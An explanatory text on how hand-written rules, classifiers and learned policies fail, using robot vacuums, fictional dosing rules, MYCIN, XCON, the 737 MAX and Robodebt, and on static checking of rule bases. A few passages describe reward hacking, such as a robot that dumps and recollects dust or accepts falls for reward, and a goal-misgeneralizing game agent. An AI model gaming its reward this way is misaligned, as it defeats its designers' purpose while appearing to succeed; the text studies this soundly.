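# How Learned Policies, Supervised Classifiers and Rule-Based Systems Fail

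## Rules, classifiers and policies: what each is and what counts as a failure

An automated decision system is a computer program that takes in information about a situation and returns a verdict or an action, without a person deciding each case. Hospitals use such systems to flag patients who may be developing sepsis, and airliners use them to avoid collisions. Engineers build them in three main ways. They can write if-then rules by hand, as the makers of "expert systems" did in the 1970s and 1980s. They can fit a model to examples labeled with the right answer, which produces a classifier. Or they can let a program act, score the results with a number called a reward, and adjust the program to increase the reward, which produces a learned policy.

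Rules, classifiers and policies fail in different places, and a test that finds one kind of fault can miss another. An engineer can notice a missing case by reading a list of rules, but can learn very little by reading the millions of numbers inside a neural network. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that developers arrive at a machine-learning system's behaviour by experiment, over a limited set of training examples, and so lack the understanding of its inner workings that safety engineers normally rely on.

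### One robot, built three ways

Take a robot vacuum cleaner in a house with stairs. It should pick up dust, and it must not fall.

The oldest solution is a rule on a drop sensor, a small device under the robot that checks for floor beneath it. The designer writes an ordered list:

1. If a drop sensor reports no floor, reverse and turn.
2. If the dust sensor reports dust, stay and suck.
3. Otherwise, drive forward.

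The designer supplies the conditions, the actions and the order. At each moment the program turns the sensor readings into a description of the situation, goes down the list, and carries out the first rule whose condition holds. With conditions $c_1, \dots, c_n$ and actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$, the robot in situation $x$ does

$$a_k, \quad \text{where } k = \min\{i : c_i(x) \text{ is true}\}.$$

*Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, calls this a "simple reflex agent". Some rule bases instead gather every rule that matches, then use a separate procedure to choose among them. Either way, how the system chooses between matching rules matters as much as the rules themselves. Suppose the designer adds "if the battery is low, drive straight to the charger" at the top of the list. The rule is sensible on its own, but because it takes priority over the others,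 the robot will drive down any staircase between it and the charger.

A rule's conditions can also fail to capture the designer's purpose. A robot vacuum is meant to avoid stairs, but its rule uses drop-sensor readings as a proxy for them. Roborock tells customers in *Why does robot cleanner refuse to clean the dark carpet?* that dark carpet triggers these sensors just as a drop would, so the robot may leave the carpet dirty. The robot can also miss a real drop. According to Tapo's *Why does My Robot Vacuum Fall Down the Stairs?*, a robot with three such sensors may still fall if one behaves abnormally. Sometimes no condition works, because the sensors cannot distinguish situations that need different actions. Russell and Norvig's example is a two-room vacuum cleaner with a dirt sensor but no location sensor. When the floor is clean, a rule to "go left" fails forever if the robot is in the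 left room, as does "go right" in the right room.

Now replace the drop sensor with a camera and a classifier. Here the designer supplies photographs of floors, each with a label ("edge" or "flat"), a family of models with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and a loss function $\ell$ that puts a number on each mistake. A training procedure then searches for the parameters that make the average loss over the sample as small as it can:

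$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big).$$

Here $x_i$ is a picture, $y_i$ its label and $f_\theta(x_i)$ the model's output. A common loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct label. If that probability is 90%, the loss for the picture is about 0.11, and if it is 10%, the loss is about 2.30. Training produces a function from pictures to scores. To make the robot act on those scores, the designer still has to pick a threshold and write a rule such as "if the score exceeds 0.5, reverse".

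A supervised classifier's errors can come from its training sample rather than from a condition someone wrote. If every photograph of stairs came from houses with wooden floors, nothing in the data separates "edge" from "wood grain", and the model may rely on the grain. The grain is then a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but that the designer did not mean the model to use. The labels can also be wrong. Because training optimizes average performance, a model can achieve an excellent average while failing on every glass staircase, if glass staircases are rare. Unless the designer weights the errors, a missed staircase also counts no more than a needless stop.

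For the third robot the designer writes neither conditions nor labels, only a reward: say, +1 for each gram of dust and −100 for each fall. The standard mathematical setting for this is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition rule $P(s' \mid s, a)$ giving the probability of each next state, a reward function $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the robot got there. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards, which in the notation of *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) is, give or take a subscript,

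$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $\tau$ is the whole run of states and actions that the policy produces and $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. To get a feel for the discount, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 10 in total when $\gamma = 0.9$, as Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, works out. The usual procedure is trial and error. The program runs the policy, records which actions preceded high returns, and makes those actions more probable.

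Santana also states the underlying assumption that the designer, instead of stating goals, picks rewards that lead the agent to accomplish those goals when it maximises them. Suppose a dusty strip along the top stair yields 5 extra grams per pass, and each pass carries a 2% chance of a fall. With a penalty of 100 per fall, the expected penalty per pass is 0.02 × 100 = 2 and the gain is 5, so the best policy is to sweep the strip and fall about once in fifty passes (ignoring discounting and assuming somebody carries the robot back up). Only a penalty above 250 would keep the robot away. The designer wanted the robot never to fall, but the reward only penalises each fall. A robot that tips its dust out and collects it again would also score well, which is reward hacking, or what Google DeepMind (2020) calls "specification gaming".

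### Breaking a specification and following a wrong one

A failure is an output or course of action that defeats the designer's purpose. By this definition, the robot that falls once in fifty passes has failed, even though it did what it was rewarded for. Researchers in dependable computing have long accepted a definition this broad, although some engineers would say that a system fails only when it departs from its specification. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues wrote that a service can fail either because it does not comply with the specification or because the specification does not adequately describe what the system is for. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise count departures from "implicitly expected" behaviour as failures.

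The same literature distinguishes faults, errors and failures. A fault is the cause, an error is the incorrect internal state it produces, and a failure is the resulting incorrect behavior that the user sees. Dirt on the sensor's lens is a fault, which stays dormant while the robot works in the middle of the room. Near the stairs, the dirt leads to the incorrect reading "floor present", which is an error, and the robot's fall is the failure.

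The dirty lens breaks a specification, since the sensor no longer reports what its maker designed it to report. Dark carpet, by contrast, stays dirty even though every part works as specified. These sensors typically shine infrared light downwards and measure what returns. Dark carpet returns little, so the sensor reports no floor and rule 1 fires. Larger systems also fail this way. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute many failures of complex systems to unforeseen interactions among components that each meet their requirements. Their examples include the Boeing 737 MCAS crashes, though in some of the cases they cite, a component fault set off the wider failure.

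Breaches of a specification and errors in the specification itself need different tests. An engineer can catch a breach by comparing behaviour with the specification, and can often automate the comparison. That test cannot detect a wrong specification. Somebody has to compare the behaviour with the purpose, which nobody has fully written down. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learned policies, gives an example of the second comparison. In one environment, the reward function covers only getting to a goal, while a separate performance function subtracts 5 points if the agent leaves a box against a wall and 10 if it leaves the box in a corner. The gap between the two scores measures how far the reward misses the purpose. This works only in toy worlds, because a designer who could write down the performance function for a real house would have used it as the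 reward.

Learned systems add a case that is harder to place. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, show that a system can competently pursue the wrong goal even when its specification is correct. In an example that *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recounts, an agent in a video game received reward if and only if it collected a coin. In training, reaching the end of the level went closely together with getting the coin, and what the agent learned was to go to the end of the level. Is this a breach or a wrong specification? One could argue for the latter: nothing the designer supplied told the two goals apart. But it seems better to count the reward function as the specification and the training levels as evidence about it, because the repairs differ. Run the failed episode through the original reward function. If the score is low, the reward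 was right and the designer needs more varied training. If the score is high, the reward itself has to change. (A system can have both problems at once.)

Earlier classifications of AI failures only partly help here. Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, sort failures by consequences, degree of human intent, preventability and the stage of the product's life at which the problem was introduced. For example, they classify the fatal Uber self-driving crash as physical harm to an individual, negligent, preventable with some difficulty, and introduced in testing. These categories may help a regulator, but an engineer can't use them to decide whether to look at a rule, a label or a reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is more useful for this. It separates cases where the designer chose the wrong objective,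 had a good objective that was impractical to check often, or had the right objective but the system failed because of poor data or an inadequate model.

### When the world differs from the training data

Many failures after a successful test come from distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system meets in use and those in its design or training. For a classifier, this means $p_{\text{train}}(x, y) \neq p_{\text{use}}(x, y)$, because the pictures, the labels, or the relation between them have changed. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) reports that models trained on scans from particular MRI machines lose accuracy on scans from others. It also describes a learned policy that flew a racing drone half a second faster than the Swiss champion. Human champions beat it easily after the organisers changed the track slightly.

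Hand-written rules can also fail on unfamiliar inputs. Russell and Norvig discuss a driving rule, "if the car in front is braking, brake", whose condition depends on recognising a brake light in a single video frame. It works for cars with a central brake light but fails behind older models with other arrangements of lights. The failure comes from the designer's assumption about cars rather than from a shift in training data. Learned systems are more worrying because their bad decisions on unfamiliar inputs can be "silent and unpredictable", as Amodei and colleagues put it.

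### Counting mistakes

Suppose the designer tests the camera classifier on 1,000 new pictures, 50 of which show a real edge.

| | Real edge | Flat floor |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier reports "edge" | 45 | 30 |
| Classifier reports "flat" | 5 | 920 |

The 30 are false positives (a needless stop) and the 5 are false negatives (a possible fall). Precision is the share of positive predictions that are right, here 45/75, or 60%. Recall is the share of actual positives that the classifier finds, here 45/50, or 90%. Doctors call these positive predictive value and sensitivity. Overall accuracy is 96.5%, but a classifier that reported "flat" for every picture would score 95% while missing every staircase.

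Precision depends on how common edges are. Suppose the robot moves to a house where only 50 pictures in 10,000 show an edge, and the same classifier has the same error rates there. It still finds 45 of the edges, but it now raises about 314 false alarms, so precision falls from 60% to roughly 13%.

Both figures also depend on the threshold. Lowering it catches more stairs but leaves more carpet unswept. Roborock has in effect made this choice for its customers by giving them no way to switch the drop sensors off. To compare classifiers without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots recall against the share of negatives wrongly flagged as the threshold moves. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting half. If two edges score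 0.9 and 0.4 and three flat floors score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the edge scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC does not depend on how common positives are, so when positives are rare, a model with a high AUROC can still raise far more false alarms than correct ones.

Policies are harder to fit into this table. A single action, such as a turn of the wheels, rarely has a correct label, and its consequences may appear a minute later. The designer therefore measures total reward or falls per hundred hours over whole runs.

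### Where the types run into each other

The three kinds of system overlap more than the robot examples suggest. A rule list that runs in a loop is already a policy in the general sense, because it maps situations to actions, so the word "learned" in "learned policy" is needed to exclude it. The camera robot combines a classifier with a rule.

Imitation learning makes classifiers and policies even less distinct. The designer steers the robot around the house by remote control and records what it senses and what the human does, instead of writing a reward. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes reward as "often either unavailable or unused" in such work. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, treats the records as labelled examples. In *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (2026), the objective is to maximise the average of $\log f_\theta(a^*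 \mid s^*)$, where $s^*$ is a recorded state and $a^*$ is the expert's action in it. This is the logarithmic loss from the stair classifier with its sign reversed. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that learning the policy becomes a classification problem when the robot has a fixed set of actions. When the actions are continuous, such as wheel speeds, it becomes a regression problem. The designer therefore fits the model like a classifier but uses it as a policy. It can learn shortcuts from the recordings, and its small mistakes can also compound, because each one changes what the robot encounters next.

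Many language models are trained first as classifiers and then as learned policies. Developers first train the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in existing text, which is classification with tens of thousands of possible labels. Many then train the same model further by reward. In this second stage, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward comes from people's preferences or from a verifier, a program or model that judges whether an answer is correct. An engineer looking for faults in the resulting model has to examine the reward as well as the text it learned from.

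## How hand-written rules fail: gaps, conflicts and outdated assumptions

People write rules with particular cases in mind, but a rule applies to every case that meets its condition, including cases its author never considered. This causes trouble even in tiny rule bases. Take three rules for dosing a drug (fictional ones, which nobody should use on a patient):

- **R1:** if the patient is 65 or over and has low kidney function, halve the dose.
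- **R2:** if the patient weighs over 100 kg, double the dose.
- **R3:** if the patient is under 65 and has normal kidney function, give the standard dose.

Each rule looks sensible on its own, because the kidneys clear many drugs from the body and heavier people often need higher doses. Together the rules refer to three yes-or-no facts, so there are eight kinds of patient.

| Age | Kidney function | Weight | Matching rules | Result |
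|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 or over | low | over 100 kg | R1, R2 | conflict: half or double |
| 65 or over | low | 100 kg or less | R1 | half |
| 65 or over | normal | over 100 kg | R2 | double |
| 65 or over | normal | 100 kg or less | none | gap |
| under 65 | low | over 100 kg | R2 | double |
| under 65 | low | 100 kg or less | none | gap |
| under 65 | normal | over 100 kg | R2, R3 | conflict: double or standard |
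| under 65 | normal | 100 kg or less | R3 | standard |

Of the eight kinds of patient, four match exactly one rule, two match no rule (gaps) and two match conflicting rules. A quick count would miss the gaps, because R1 matches two kinds of patient, R2 four and R3 two, which adds up to eight. But R2 overlaps once with each of the other rules, so two kinds are counted twice and two have no rule.

When no rule covers a patient, the program might stop, return nothing, or leave the previous patient's dose on the screen. Designers often add a catch-all such as "otherwise, give the standard dose". Every patient then gets a dose, but a slim 50-year-old with failing kidneys gets a full dose of a drug her body cannot clear. Without the catch-all, the nurse might have seen a blank screen and asked a doctor.

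When rules conflict, their order can determine the dose. For a heavy 70-year-old with poor kidneys, a program that stops at the first match gives half the standard dose if R1 comes first and double if R2 does, so swapping two lines changes the dose fourfold. A program that applies both rules gives the standard dose, which neither rule recommends. Some rule languages try to settle conflicts by preferring the more specific rule. In OPS, a language from the 1970s, a rule takes priority if it matches all the facts its rival matches and more, as McDermott explains in *The Formative Years*. That doesn't help here because R1 tests age and kidney function while R2 tests only weight, so the program has to use some other tie-break, which will have nothing to do with medicine.

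A case that matches exactly one rule can still get an unsafe result. A heavy 50-year-old with low kidney function matches only R2 and gets a double dose. This may be the most dangerous row in the table, but a check for gaps and conflicts wouldn't flag it. Whoever wrote R1 presumably thought of kidney trouble as a problem of old age.

With three facts, a designer can look at every row. In general, $n$ yes-or-no conditions give $2^n$ cases, because each new condition doubles the number. Ten conditions give 1,024 cases, twenty give about a million and thirty give about a billion. A rule that tests $k$ of the $n$ conditions covers $2^{n-k}$ of them. Rules with few conditions therefore reach many cases that their authors never pictured, while rules with many conditions leave more gaps. (Some combinations never occur in practice, but somebody has to work out which.)

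### Thresholds, and people who stay below them

R1 treats a patient of 64 years and 364 days differently from the same patient two days later. That difference is arbitrary, and when a rule's cutoff applies to a measured quantity instead of age, small measurement errors can also cause large differences in treatment. Suppose "low" kidney function means a score below 60, a patient's true score is 61, and the test has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 4. About 40% of the patient's tests will come out below 60, and two tests in the same week will fall on opposite sides of the cutoff about 48% of the time. With the catch-all in place, a slim 70-year-old would then get half the dose after one test and the full dose after the other.

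A dose proportional to the kidney score would avoid the jump, since moving from 61 to 59 would change the dose by about 3%. Designers still choose thresholds because staff can remember and auditors can check them. Sometimes designers also want a sharp line, as with a voting age.

Thresholds can also fail when people know where they are and change their behaviour to stay below them. US rules have long required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers responded by splitting large deposits into smaller ones. Congress made this splitting a crime in 1986. People also adjust in legal ways. British firms must register for value-added tax once their turnover passes a set level, and *VAT Notches, Voluntary Registration, and Bunching* (Liu, Lockwood and colleagues, 2021) found more firms than expected just below it. A threshold chosen from past records will therefore probably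 work less well once people know about it.

### What experts leave out

Stanford researchers built the expert system MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on blood infections and meningitis. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, reports that it scored better in this field than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as specialists. But if a user told MYCIN that the patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The antibiotic would presumably kill the bacteria, but cholera kills by draining the body of fluid, and the patient would most likely die long before the course ended.

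None of MYCIN's rules had malfunctioned. They could refer to bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not to illness or death, so nobody could have added "first keep the patient alive" without extending that vocabulary. MYCIN also had no model of how diseases cause symptoms or how treatments cure diseases, as Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) note in *Expert Systems*.

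MYCIN handled bacteria that were not on its list more safely than it handled cholera. If a doctor entered one, the program replied "unrecognized response". Legionella, the cause of Legionnaires' disease, was missing because scientists came to understand it only after MYCIN was finished. The reply was unhelpful, but it showed the doctor that the program didn't cover the bacterium, whereas the cholera advice looked like any other recommendation. McCarthy called such systems "brittle", meaning that they are hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually give no sign of having reached their limits.

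McCarthy accepted that a real physician would know to treat the diarrhoea, but the experts he consulted disagreed about whether that was enough. Some would have sold MYCIN to doctors if someone kept it up to date, while others thought it was far from usable outside experiments. They were disagreeing about how much the system's safety should depend on its user, an issue that later contributed to deaths in the Boeing 737 MAX.

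Why not simply ask experts for the missing rules? Developers tried, and found that experts cannot list everything they know. The best-documented case is XCON, an expert system that configured computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC let customers choose from hundreds of components, so most orders were one of a kind. XCON checked each order, added missing parts and worked out where everything went. (Its original name was R1, which has nothing to do with the dosing rule.)

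McDermott, who built the first version at Carnegie Mellon, had a prototype of about 250 rules by April 1979. It configured simple orders correctly, and he guessed that it had about half the knowledge it needed. By September it had 750 rules, because handling the special cases had taken twice as many rules as the basic task.

McDermott got most of this knowledge by showing experts the program's output and letting them object. Each objection usually produced several rules, because the mistake reminded the expert of related situations. He concluded that experts could apparently supply missing knowledge only when they saw a mistake that revealed it. He wrote two subtasks as fixed procedures because the experts swore that he already had all the relevant knowledge, but they turned out to be wrong.

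Bobrow and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch more than one expert solve real problems instead of relying on experts' descriptions of how they work. The makers of the Dipmeter Advisor, which interpreted measurements from oil wells, discovered late in the project that their expert worked very differently from others in the field.

XCON's early record shows that a rule-based system can do well in a test and still contain many faults. In late 1979 six experts checked its output for 50 orders. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and judged the system ready for regular use. Yet from May to December 1980, staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. These fell fairly evenly into five groups: wrong component data, wrong rules, missing rules, input errors, and confusion by the person filing the report. If the groups were exactly equal, XCON's own data or rules were at fault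 in about 24% of orders. McDermott attributed this to XCON having processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

In 1980, a plant manager objected that XCON added the missing parts to incomplete orders, which was one of the main reasons DEC had wanted it. The plant usually assembled whatever it could from the original order while somebody called the customer. XCON's output showed which orders were incomplete, but the plant couldn't build from it. The rules correctly did what DEC had specified, but the specification didn't fit the way the plant worked. McDermott's team then added a second pass that configured only what the customer had ordered.

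### Keeping 6,200 rules up to date

A correct rule can become wrong when the world changes. XCON's rules described DEC's products, which DEC kept changing. McDermott recorded the size of the rule base up to 1980. Later counts come from *R1 And Beyond*, by Polit, who worked at DEC; from Bobrow and colleagues; and from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987).

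| Date | Rules | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | prototype for simple orders |
| September 1979 | about 750 | special cases added |
| June 1980 | about 500 | after a complete rewrite |
| December 1980 | about 850 | new functions and corrections |
| about 1984 | 2,500 | all VAX-11 computers made in the US |
| 1986 | about 3,500 | other computer families added |
| 1987 | 6,200 | increasingly hard to change |

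The last three dates are roughly when the counts were published, so the apparent jump between 1986 and 1987 may be partly due to a delay in reporting. Some of the growth came from new products and some from earlier omissions. Bobrow and colleagues attribute about 35% of the roughly 2,500 rules added to the original system to new types of computer, and slightly under 40% to major refinements of the existing knowledge.

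Maintainers had to change existing rules as well as add new ones. Soloway and colleagues estimated that about half the rules changed each year. For a rule base of 6,200, that is about 3,100 rules a year, or about a dozen every working day. AT&T engineers who built a similar system for telephone equipment saw similar rates for some of their products. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993), in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, add that DEC's product knowledge had become too complex for one person to maintain. DEC divided the rules into modules so that maintainers could specialise.

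XCON was nonetheless a success. It configured over 97% of VAX-11 orders by 1986, and Bobrow and colleagues heard that it was repaying its development cost every few months. But DEC had to keep paying trained people to maintain it, and Polit warned that a system without updates would quickly become obsolete. This happened to a group at Xerox, who spent three months on a prototype to help technicians repair a troublesome computer disk, then put the project aside for three months. By the time they came back, Xerox had replaced the disk with a simpler one, which made the rules useless.

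### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

An error in the input data might delay a delivery at DEC, but a wrong reading from a single sensor contributed to each of two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which together killed 346 people.

The plane's engines were larger and further forward than those on earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counteract this. Its rule, put simply, was to move the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down if the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and the angle of attack was too high. The plane had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

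The original rule also required a high g-force, measured by a separate sensor, and could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended MCAS to low-speed flight, dropped the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees (US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*). After these changes, a single faulty sensor could trigger a much larger stabiliser movement. MCAS could also activate repeatedly if the reading stayed high.

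In October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a left sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. In its final report, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019) traced the error to a probable miscalibration during an earlier repair. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the pilots eventually lost control. Five months later, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after its left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees. Ethiopia's investigators reported in 2019 that the right sensor's reading never went much above 15 degrees.

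The sensor was faulty, but MCAS responded to its reading as Boeing had specified. The specification was wrong because it treated one sensor's reading as the plane's true angle of attack. Comparing it with the other sensor's reading would have shown a difference of about 59 degrees on the Ethiopian flight.

Boeing's safety analysis also relied on pilots, much as MYCIN's defenders relied on doctors. It assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted activation within about four seconds. The House committee found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic. When the US Federal Aviation Administration cleared the plane to fly again in 2020, it required a new version of the rule. MCAS now compares both sensors and switches off if their readings differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It activates only once per episode of high angle of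 attack, and pilots can always overpower it.

### Robodebt and the average fortnight

The Australian government's "Robodebt" scheme, which began in 2015, used a simpler rule on a much larger scale. Its purpose was to find people who had received too much in welfare payments. The law set each payment by the person's income in that fortnight, but the tax office held only totals for longer periods, often a full year. If a recipient did not supply payslips or other details, the program spread the total evenly:

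$$\text{assumed fortnightly income} = \frac{\text{annual income}}{26}.$$

Suppose somebody earns A\$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, loses the job, and then claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. The formula spreads the annual total of A\$26,000 evenly over the year, at A\$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above A\$100, the program calculates an overpayment of A\$450 for each fortnight on benefits, or A\$5,850 in all, although the person owes nothing.

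The average is correct for a person with steady earnings, so a tester who tried only such cases would have found no problem. But many welfare recipients have irregular work, which is often why they need the payments.

The program correctly followed the department's requirements, and the tax office's totals were generally accurate. The error was in the requirements themselves, which called for averaging even though this violated the law. Finding it meant comparing the requirements with the law. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had made this comparison in 2014 and advised that the proposal did not fit the legislation.

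When the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy put the unlawful debts at about A\$1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A\$751 million of this.

### Are rule failures repeatable and traceable?

Engineers often defend hand-written rules because their failures are at least repeatable and traceable. The same input gives the same output, so an investigator can reproduce a failure and find the rule responsible. In Robodebt, the same figures produce the same false debt each time, and anybody who sees the formula can find the division by 26. The error is therefore easy to diagnose, but the program also repeats it for everyone with irregular earnings.

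Investigators can reproduce the behavior of other systems only if they know the internal state as well as the obvious inputs. MCAS could switch between the left and right sensors from one flight to the next, so a plane with a faulty left sensor could misbehave on one flight and fly normally on another under the same conditions.

Errors are harder to trace when one rule changes the facts that another rule uses. In the dosing example, suppose the standard dose is 100 mg and we add a safety rule, R4: "if the dose is above 150 mg, reduce it to 150 mg". If R2 runs before R4, a heavy patient's dose doubles to 200 mg and is then reduced to 150 mg. If R4 runs first, it leaves the 100 mg dose unchanged, and R2 then doubles it to 200 mg. A log will correctly record that R2 produced the overdose, but both rules worked as written. The fault is in their order, which may not appear in either rule.

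An engineer can find a conflict between rules in a minute when the system has only four, but finding one in XCON was harder. XCON took about 1,000 steps to configure a typical order, and McDermott estimated that each step offered an average of three possible paths. The number of possible interactions also grows much faster than the number of rules. XCON's 750 rules in 1979 formed about 281,000 pairs, while 6,200 rules form about 19 million. Most of those pairs never compete, because XCON's developers grouped the rules by subtask, but a maintainer still has to know which ones do.

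*Configuration Expert Systems* (Neumann, 1988) reports that the people who maintained XCON found it increasingly difficult to make rules fire in the right order. Over the years, programmers had used various tricks to force the order they wanted, and some rules served more than one situation. A maintainer who wanted to change a rule could see from the log which rules had fired, but could not be sure why the rule was there, and so could not tell what the change would break.

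I think the defence holds for small rule bases and for larger ones whose rules rarely affect each other. By the late 1980s it no longer held for XCON, although programmers could still read every rule. DEC responded with RIME, a new rule language in which programmers assign each rule to a subtask and state the order of the steps.

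## How faults in a rule base are found

A program can find many faults in a rule base without running the rules, because they are in a form that it can read and compare. Engineers call this static checking. It can begin before the system can handle a single case, and it covers cases that no tester has thought of.

The patterns that static checkers look for have standard names. In the table below, rule $i$ has condition $c_i$ and action $a_i$, and the examples build on the three dosing rules.

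| Anomaly | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Some case satisfies both $c_i$ and $c_j$, but $a_i$ and $a_j$ are incompatible | R1 halves a patient's dose and R2 doubles it |
| Redundancy | Two rules have the same condition and the same action | Two doctors each enter R1 |
| Subsumption | Two rules have the same action, and every case that satisfies $c_i$ also satisfies $c_j$ | "If the patient is 80 or over and has low kidney function, halve the dose" (R1 already covers this) |
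| Circularity | A chain of rules leads back to its own start | "High-risk patients need weekly tests" and "patients who need weekly tests are high-risk" |
| Missing rule | Some case satisfies no condition | A slim 70-year-old with normal kidneys |

Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992), in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, call these anomalies rather than errors because some are harmless. A circular pair can work well if the program detects loops and the user can supply either fact directly. A subsumed rule is also harmless at first, but if the hospital later changes R1 to quarter the dose and forgets to update the rule for the over-80s, the two rules will conflict for those patients.

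### ONCOCIN and CHECK

One of the first static checkers came from Stanford in 1982 and was built for ONCOCIN, an expert system that advised doctors on chemotherapy for patients in cancer trials. The checker, described in Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe's *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, first groups the rules that set the same value in the same context, such as the dose of one drug within one drug combination. For each group, it builds a table of every combination of the facts that the rules mention, then reports any row that has no rule, conflicting rules or redundant rules.

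In their worked example, the dose of the drug Cytoxan depended on three facts: whether the patient's blood counts were normal, whether this was the first cycle of chemotherapy, and whether it was the first cycle after significant radiation. Of the eight combinations, two had no rule, one had conflicting rules and one had a redundant pair of rules. The program could print a draft of a missing rule in English, with the dose left blank for the expert to fill in.

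Two other rules gave different doses in the same situation, but the checker correctly ignored them. One was a default rule, which ONCOCIN tried only after the ordinary rules had failed. A checker therefore has to account for the order in which the system tries its rules.

Suwa and colleagues ran the checker while they were still building ONCOCIN, and it found missing rules that their cancer specialist had overlooked, though they don't say how many. Most of the conflicts and redundancies arose because somebody had assigned a rule to the wrong context. The checker also proposed some rules for impossible cases, because it had no information ruling out, for example, pregnant male patients. One of these false alarms was useful because it led the team to notice that several yes-or-no facts were alternative values of a single fact.

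A table for ten facts with three possible values each would need $3^{10}$, or 59,049, rows. ONCOCIN's tables stayed small because its rules split into many groups. Preece and colleagues had two rule bases of their own, with about 150 and 500 rules, but splitting these would hardly have helped because over 90% of their rules set the same value.

Lockheed's CHECK program, which Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues (1987) describe in *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness*, compared rules two at a time instead. For each pair, it recorded whether the conditions were the same, different or contradictory, or whether one included the other, and did the same for the conclusions. It also recorded which rules' conclusions fed into other rules' conditions, and searched these links for loops. Comparing every pair of $n$ rules takes $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons, far fewer than the number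 of rows in a large table.

The shortcut makes CHECK less thorough. R1 tests age and kidney function while R2 tests weight, so by Preece and colleagues' account, CHECK would record their conditions as "different" and miss the conflict. When CHECK searches for gaps, it looks for individual values that no rule mentions, but not for uncovered combinations of values.

### Asking a solver for a patient

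A satisfiability solver can search all the combinations without listing them. The engineer gives it a formula built from true-or-false variables using "and" ($\land$), "or" ($\lor$) and "not" ($\lnot$). The solver either returns values that make the formula true or proves that none exist.

For the dosing rules, let $o$ mean that the patient is 65 or over, $l$ that kidney function is low, and $h$ that the patient weighs over 100 kg. R1 applies when $o \land l$, R2 when $h$, and R3 when $\lnot o \land \lnot l$. R1 and R2 prescribe different doses, so they conflict if any patient satisfies

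$$(o \land l) \land h.$$

The solver returns $o = l = h = \text{true}$, which represents a patient aged 65 or over who has low kidney function and weighs more than 100 kg. The same query for R1 and R3 has no solution, because nobody is both under 65 and 65 or over. This proves the two rules can never conflict.

To find a gap, the engineer asks for a patient whom every rule misses:

$$\lnot(o \land l) \land \lnot h \land \lnot(\lnot o \land \lnot l).$$

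The solver might first return the slim older patient with normal kidneys. The engineer adds a clause that excludes this patient and asks again, and the solver returns the slim younger patient with low kidney function. A third query has no solution, so there are no other gaps.

Solvers are fast because they can rule out many cases at once. If $h$ is true, the gap formula is false whatever the values of $o$ and $l$, so a solver can discard half the patients in one step. The hardest formulas can still take exponential time. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers also handle numbers and text. Given the conditions that a patient is at least 65, has a kidney score below 60 and weighs more than 100 kg, an SMT solver could return a 65-year-old with a score of 59 who weighs 101 kg.

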